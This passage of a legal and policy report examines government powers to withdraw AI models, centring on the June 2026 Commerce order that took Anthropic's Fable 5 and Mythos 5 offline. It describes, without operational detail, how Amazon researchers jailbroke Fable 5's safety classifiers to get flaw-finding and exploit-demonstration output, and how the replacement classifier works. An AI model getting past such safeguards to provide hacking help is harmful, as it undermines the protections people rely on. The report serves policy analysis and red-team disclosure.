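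The rule governed where companies could send model weights, and did not give BIS a general power to make a company stop serving a model in the United States. The Federal Register (2025) lists 13 January as the date it took effect, but companies had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so no company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. Thirteen months later, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by writing to one company instead of setting a threshold for all.

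### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, borrows the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law. Article 3 defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service, or disable it. Under these definitions, removing a download page would be a withdrawal, and disabling the copies people had already installed would be a recall.

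Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Act treats the general-purpose models inside them separately. *Article 93* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The drafters did not adapt the definitions to models. For a hosted model, a recall presumably means switching it off. The provider of an open-weight model could not get the copies back, but the definition of recall requires only a measure "aiming" at that result, so a serious attempt might be enough.

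National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can test a model through the provider's interface, ask for source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce an EU-wide risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Withdrawal is more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". A judge would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

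A provider that ignores a "request" faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This is much like Italy's deal with OpenAI, except that the service can stay available during the talks.

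The Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, according to the text on Springlex (2024), a legal documentation site. The authority must state its exact reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though in an emergency it can act without hearing from the provider first.

Article 93 makes no exception for open-weight models. The Commission could tell the provider of such a model to take down the official download page, and fine the provider for refusing. But the power applies only to providers, and downloading the file does not make someone a provider. Authorities can still act against some downloaded copies through the products that contain them. If a firm in Lyon sells medical software built on a downloaded model, the firm is the provider of an AI system, and French authorities can order it to withdraw the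 software if it is dangerous. Neither power applies to someone who runs the same model at home for private use.

The European Commission could start using its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed parts of the Act shortly beforehand, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 93. As of December 2026, the Commission has had the power for only four months, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use it.

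### Evidence, appeals and open weights

| Rule | Who could order what | What they had to show | Appeal | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | A court could issue an injunction at the Attorney General's request | A violation and, in general, a threat of irreparable injury | Higher courts | Shutdown duty ended where the developer's control ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | BIS could refuse a licence to export weights | Training above the threshold | Within the Commerce Department | Exempt |
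| EU AI Act, Article 93, in force | The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | EU courts | Covered, but only through the provider |

The EU power is the broadest of the three, but it is slow unless the Commission treats a case as urgent. SB 1047 would have required a lawsuit. BIS could have acted quickly on a number alone, whether or not the model was dangerous.

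None of these rules provided a practical way to retrieve published weights, so control over an open-weight model has to come mostly before its release. Yet the voluntary pre-release reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 exempted open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that administration officials told AI companies in August they were considering extending the reviews to these models.

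## The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting, but not requiring, AI developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. The Associated Press called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

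### From the release to the letter

Anthropic and the government had been discussing these models since April, when the company announced Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. The programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

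The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that kind of access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a telecommunications firm without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). Either way, some officials already distrusted Anthropic when it released its next models.

On 9 June Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the general public. Both ran on the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous security work. An older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

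Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. Sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday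 evening and Friday morning.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. According to Politico's account, as relayed by the Korean news site Digital Today, officials had to wait about 75 minutes for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call, and three more calls followed.

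If the 90-minute deadline began at 1 p.m., it ended at 2:30 p.m. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national could have access to either model. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics about the danger. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic's users had lost access to the models.

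### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

After 5:21 p.m., Anthropic needed a licence to serve Fable 5 to a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, but could still serve an American in the same office without one. Anthropic would have had little basis for telling them apart, because they could share an employer, a location and the same kind of email address, and it had never asked either for their nationality. Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off.

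Blocking connections by country, as OpenAI had done in Italy, would have left a Canadian in Chicago with access. Business customers made the problem worse, because a firm that builds Fable 5 into its product sends Anthropic requests on behalf of its own customers, whom Anthropic may know nothing about.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company would have had to separate its own staff by nationality, even if it needed foreign engineers to investigate the fault.

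The requirement in the letter took effect immediately, under threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could apply for licences, but it could not lawfully serve foreigners while it waited for them, so it suspended both models for everyone. Given a few months, it might have built a system to restore access for verified Americans. Kaspersky, by comparison, had more than three months between the American ban on its antivirus software and the date it had to stop sending updates.

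Officials seem to have wanted the models taken offline for everyone. Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively required this, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The administration had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, which would have affected Americans too. In the opinion article *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis argues that officials wanted a complete shutdown and wrote the order around foreigners because export control was the only legal tool they had ready. His account fits Lutnick's reply. It also explains why the order was so poor at singling out dangerous users, since it covered a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

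### Identity checks and cloud access

Some people thought Anthropic was preparing to readmit Americans by checking their documents. It had updated its privacy policy on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, to say that it might ask some users for identification. The timing was a coincidence, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. The company had announced in December that it would look for users under 18, and in April that a contractor called Persona would check documents. An Anthropic engineer said the policy update had nothing to do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

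Those checks would not have been enough anyway. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a passport, a driver's licence or a national identity card as acceptable. Driver's licences in most American states do not show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get them. A passport shows citizenship, but the ordinary deemed export rule exempts permanent residents, so someone with a German passport might not have needed an export licence. Anthropic would also have had to collect immigration papers, and its business customers would have had to do the same for everyone who used their products.

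Anthropic never had to try this, because the government lifted the controls first. When Commerce restored access for some users on 26 June, it approved organisations by name and allowed their foreign employees to use the model, which removed the need to check individuals.

Access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also stopped, although the letter went to Anthropic. Access through these services was slower to return. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be back on its own website and tools on 1 July, and promised to restore cloud access "as quickly as possible".

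### Who still had a model to use

The order did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models. The company said it had disabled the models for customers but did not say whether its staff still had access. Some of the Americans probably did. Anthropic spent the next two weeks training a new classifier for Fable 5 and measuring how well it blocked Amazon's technique, which would have been hard to do without running the model. The letter of 26 June exempted only Anthropic's foreign employees, which makes sense if the Americans had never needed an exemption.

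The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover Mythos Preview, the version that Glasswing partners had been using since April. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, a security consultancy, confirmed that they still had it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Some of the organisations with the most software to protect therefore kept a capable tool for finding flaws, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the partners that lost access.

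### What the bypass did

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They asked for the kind of help that software defenders normally want, and the model found several flaws in existing code. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic described this as a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a specific behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, it said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

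By 30 June Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models, and it reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models could identify the same flaws. These included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

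Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The most telling support came from some of the government officials involved, who later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading because GPT-5.5 could do the same things, according to a New York Times report that Christakis cites. Those officials were anonymous, so this evidence is only suggestive.

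Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is open to question. After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The list puts finding flaws that other models can already find in a low-risk category, which the classifiers often block as a precaution, and exploit development in a high-risk category, which Anthropic expects them to block. Fable 5 wrote a simple demonstration of a known flaw, which is far less than a finished attack, and the other models could write it too. But it was still close to what the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

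David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's view on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner both sides trusted had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious.

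Sacks and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the model had actually produced with what other models could produce, while Sacks worried about what else people might obtain by the same method.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks also said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused to do either. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the problem was "not a real issue" and that the company would do nothing. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

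The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic did decline to take the models down voluntarily, since they stayed up until the letter came. It is less clear whether it also declined to repair them, because 90 minutes was not enough time to train and test a classifier, and the eventual repair took more than two weeks. Anthropic's only practical options on Friday afternoon were to withdraw the models or argue, and it chose to argue.

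Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while it and the government reviewed the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had taken the matter seriously and moved to fix it or pause access, the order "would have never happened". This may be hindsight, but a voluntary pause would have done Anthropic less harm than more than 18 days offline. It would also have meant withdrawing a product used by a great many people over a threat that, according to Anthropic, nobody had explained to it.

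Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

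A US official had earlier told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. Neither the official nor Kessler gave results or said how much testing took place between Thursday's call and Friday's letter. The claim that the government had independent evidence of a serious danger therefore remains unconfirmed.

The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Semafor, which published the report, could not say what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it would explain why the White House acted so quickly and chose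 export controls much better than the Amazon report does.

### The new classifier

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found its first changes inadequate. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

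The result was an additional classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment, as reported by Anthropic, sounds more favourable than the official's account of the talks. Both could be true, since a system can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

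A rate of 99 per cent is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. A hundred blocked requests from one account should also attract attention, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns. The classifier makes the technique slower and riskier to use, which is about as much as a filter of this kind can do.

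The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rise in the error rate affects many people. For example, if Fable 5 received 10 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them used Amazon's technique, the classifier would stop at least 990 of those. If it also wrongly stopped one in 200 of the others, about 50,000 harmless requests would go to Opus 4.8, roughly 50 for each harmful one. Anthropic has not published the real figures, but said it would refine the classifier to reduce these errors.

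*Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this trade absurd because Amazon's supposed jailbreak had amounted to a request to fix some code, which is also what debugging is. The argument is slightly unfair, since the classifier can also check what the model is about to write, but it explains why the errors fell on programmers. Some of the people who lost the better model's help were fixing the same flaws that worried the government.

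### How access returned

Commerce eased the controls on Friday 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick said that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

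| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 restored |
| Approved US organisations | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 returning | Mythos 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | Expansion under discussion |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Needed a licence for both | Needed a licence for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |

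The version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. This made sense if the main concern was who could use the underlying model, because vetted organisations with a list of employees are easier to supervise than the public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Although the formal licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5.

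Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that are much more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It said it would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on common standards, including a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with government testers. Lutnick's June letter had already mentioned a commitment to cooperate on releases, so Anthropic's promises were probably among the conditions for getting its models back, though neither side published a formal agreement.

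### What the shutdown may have prevented

If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who wanted to find the flaws described in Amazon's report could have used GPT-5.5 during the shutdown, or downloaded Kimi K2.7 and run it where neither Commerce nor Moonshot AI could switch it off.

The government's best reply is that on 12 June nobody knew how much the technique could unlock. Amazon had shown that one kind of request got through. With some work, the same approach might have unlocked attacks that only Mythos 5 could devise. Tests on the other models covered only what the technique had done so far, so they could not show what it might do with a stronger model underneath. A hosted model can be restored after a few weeks, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might last much longer. On this view, it was reasonable to switch Fable 5 off first and investigate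 afterwards.

This would also explain why the government took no action against GPT-5.5, since jailbreaking a model only gives access to what that model can do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they were less capable than Mythos.

A few weeks' delay could also have been useful. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. However, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws, and most of Amazon's findings did not justify that. Mythos 5's users already had its hacking abilities with fewer safeguards, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Concern about who was on the Glasswing list better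 explains why the order covered Mythos 5.

Uncertainty about whether a worse jailbreak exists justifies a short pause more easily than a long one. Anthropic had warned when it released Fable 5 that it probably could not make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. If the possibility of a worse one were enough to keep a model as capable as Mythos offline, Fable 5 could never have returned. Commerce let it return with a filter aimed mainly at one technique, so officials must have decided during those 18 days that the remaining risk was acceptable, though they did not say why.

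## The legal basis of the order and the controls that followed

No court decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the department lifted its order first. Since then, the government has tried to influence releases in advance through a voluntary review whose rules it keeps secret.

### What the letter cited

Bloomberg published Commerce's letter on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it. The letter covered every foreign national in the world. Commerce's earlier "is informed" letters to chip companies had concerned particular customers in China, and a public rule often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

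Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used that provision against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

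Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the letter its closest reading and finds its first citation, section 744.22, odd. That section concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans, and Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence work the models would help with. Commerce could reply that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name. That explains why officials wanted a broad order, but it doesn't show that section 744.22 permits one.

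The second provision fits better because it concerns the technology rather than a particular kind of customer. But both provisions let Commerce control only exports. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet, the model stays on its server, so Commerce needed to explain what Anthropic had exported to that user.

### Weights, answers or access

Rozenshtein considers model weights the cleanest fit for export law, since whoever has the weights has the technology itself. Sending them to Toronto would be an export under any definition, and giving a copy to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and any partner that wanted to keep a copy abroad, while everyone else would have kept access.

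Commerce could also have argued that the model's answers were themselves exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for attacking computers. If Fable 5 explained to the woman in Toronto how to build such software, Anthropic might have exported technology to Canada even though the weights had not moved. The release would be hard to dispute because the answer would be on her screen.

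However, this theory does not match the letter. Lutnick required a licence for the two models and did not mention any type of answer, or any controlled item that answers might help someone build. The theory would also cover only a small part of what people use Fable 5 for. It would not apply to a corrected spreadsheet, and it might not apply to most of what Amazon's researchers obtained, because the regulations exempt published information and Anthropic maintains that the flaws were already publicly known. To cut off all foreigners on this basis, Commerce would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

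Commerce's order treated access to a model as an export, so Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5 whenever a foreigner used it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending export law to the "mere usage" of a model. Commerce kept the same theory when it relaxed the controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to "export" Mythos 5 to approved organisations, although they were getting access to the model and not a copy of it.

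### What counts as a release

The deemed export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a foreigner who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. By this test, a passenger on a jet has not received the plans for its engine. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but does not see the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

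BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Chinese company could rent time on American chips it was not allowed to buy, because the chips stayed in the data centre.

The rules on ordinary software don't help Commerce either. A computer translates source code into object code, the instructions that it runs. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

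Commerce's best argument is based on distillation. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, Anthropic gives away part of the technology with each answer. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied abilities from its models this way. The Harvard essay replies that if object code does not become a controlled release just because it can be reverse engineered, access to a model should not become one just because the model can be distilled.

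The comparison is not perfect, because a distiller can copy a useful ability without ever working out how the original model produces it. But distillation is an argument for limiting bulk use, not for cutting off everyone. Even Alpaca, a small model, took 52,000 examples. Someone who asked Fable 5 fifty questions a day would take

52,000 ÷ 50 = 1,040 days,

or nearly three years, to collect that many answers, and copying a frontier model's hacking skills would presumably take far more. A serious distiller would spread the questions over many accounts, which makes the copying harder to spot. Anthropic could still look for that pattern without knowing anyone's nationality.

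The regulations also exempt published software, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption. It creates a difficulty for Commerce even though Anthropic never let the public copy Fable 5. If using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had given Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which looks much like publication. Otherwise, Anthropic had not exported anything to its users. This argument would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

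The government had no obviously better law to use. The list entry that might have covered the weights had been dropped along with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has nothing like an "is informed" letter. Commerce could probably have defended its order as applied to foreign engineers with access to the weights, but it would have had much more trouble defending it for ordinary customers.

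### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Members voted to give Commerce power over remote access because they thought the department lacked it. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" and called this a major loophole, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows.

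Lawler and his colleagues worried mainly about chips. One of them, Michael Baumgartner, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced American chips in a data centre outside the United States. Commerce could stop the firm from buying the chips but not from using them over the Internet. Under the bill, Commerce could require a licence if it decided that this use threatened national security.

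The bill would also cover AI models. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk. The foreign person need not be abroad, so the definition would include a Canadian in Chicago using a model on a server in Virginia. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned regulations but would not need their approval.

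Commerce may have had this power in June despite the vote. One chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. But BIS had declined to treat cloud services as exports, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, says the bureau had been trying for 15 years to clarify how its controls applied to cloud computing. Commerce would have had to explain to a judge why its view had changed.

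The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still in committee in June, when Commerce sent its letter.

### Speech and the Legion lawsuit

Anyone challenging the order could also have argued that it restricted speech. Mark and Scher, who want the government to restrict dangerous models, consider this argument in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and so are closer to object code than to the source code in Bernstein's and Junger's cases. But they think it probably does protect a model's answers, because people use models to express themselves and have a right to read what others produce.

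If so, requiring a licence to use a model is a prior restraint on speech, as Judge Patel held in 1997 that the encryption rules were. Courts accept some such licensing schemes if the government sets clear standards, decides quickly, allows appeals to a court, and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Lutnick set no standard that Anthropic could meet, and his order was to last until BIS sent another letter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies usually face, though judges can still hear claims that an agency has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

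The government would have answered that it was regulating what the model could do to a computer, regardless of what its answers expressed. Judge Richey accepted a similar argument about Philip Karn's disk of encryption code in 1996. Courts apply a more lenient test to this kind of regulation, and Mark and Scher think it doesn't require the procedural safeguards. Courts also give the government considerable deference on national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

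The order covered foreigners who used Fable 5 to write letters or study history, which is a lot of speech to restrict over a concern about hacking. American customers would have had a weaker case against the order, because Commerce never barred them from using the models.

The only customer known to have sued was Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

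Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions statute that protects informational materials, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Legion argued that using a model over the Internet was not a release.

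Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on any of these questions. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

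Anthropic was not a party to the case. It had the strongest grounds to sue, but it was negotiating with the officials it would have sued, and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution. Amodei had also written that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, which might have made a lawsuit awkward. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that his position could have weakened Anthropic's case, though it would not have made the order legal.

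An order like this can have much of its effect before a court considers it. Customers have no quick way to challenge it, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

### The voluntary review

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the voluntary review of unreleased models. The Federal Register published the text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

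The agencies had to devise classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold. The NSA's director would decide which models reached it and label them "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

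Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though many people understood them as a review before its public release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 March could let a bank's security team use it on 31 March, but the executive order does not specify when everyone else could have it. The developer and the government could agree to restrict it to trusted partners indefinitely.

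An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final version allows 30, and has no provision for tests that take longer or for disagreements between the developer and the government about the results. In principle the developer can release the model anyway. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies have enough staff, since CISA has lost a third of its workforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review will miss models if major developers decline to take part or the agencies define covered models too narrowly.

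The executive order states that nothing in the section on these reviews authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this "a stark contradiction" of that sentence. The requirement contradicted the disclaimer in spirit but probably not in law, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a separate clause preserves departments' existing powers. Another clause prevents anyone from going to court to enforce the order, so developers could not rely on the disclaimer for protection against the requirement.

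### GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

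The government delayed GPT-5.6 before finishing the rules for reviewing it, since the voluntary framework was not due until August. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that it agreed under an implicit threat, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have had ordinary reasons to cooperate, and a limited release would hurt it much less than a shutdown. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that promotes technology, reaches a similar conclusion. It presents the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof of its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the executive order, that the voluntary testing would amount to compulsory approval.

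Unlike the withdrawal of Fable 5, the delay of GPT-5.6 did not take a working tool away from any customer, because nobody had built a product on the model yet. OpenAI also chose its first users by name, so it did not have to check the nationality of millions of people.

### The unpublished framework

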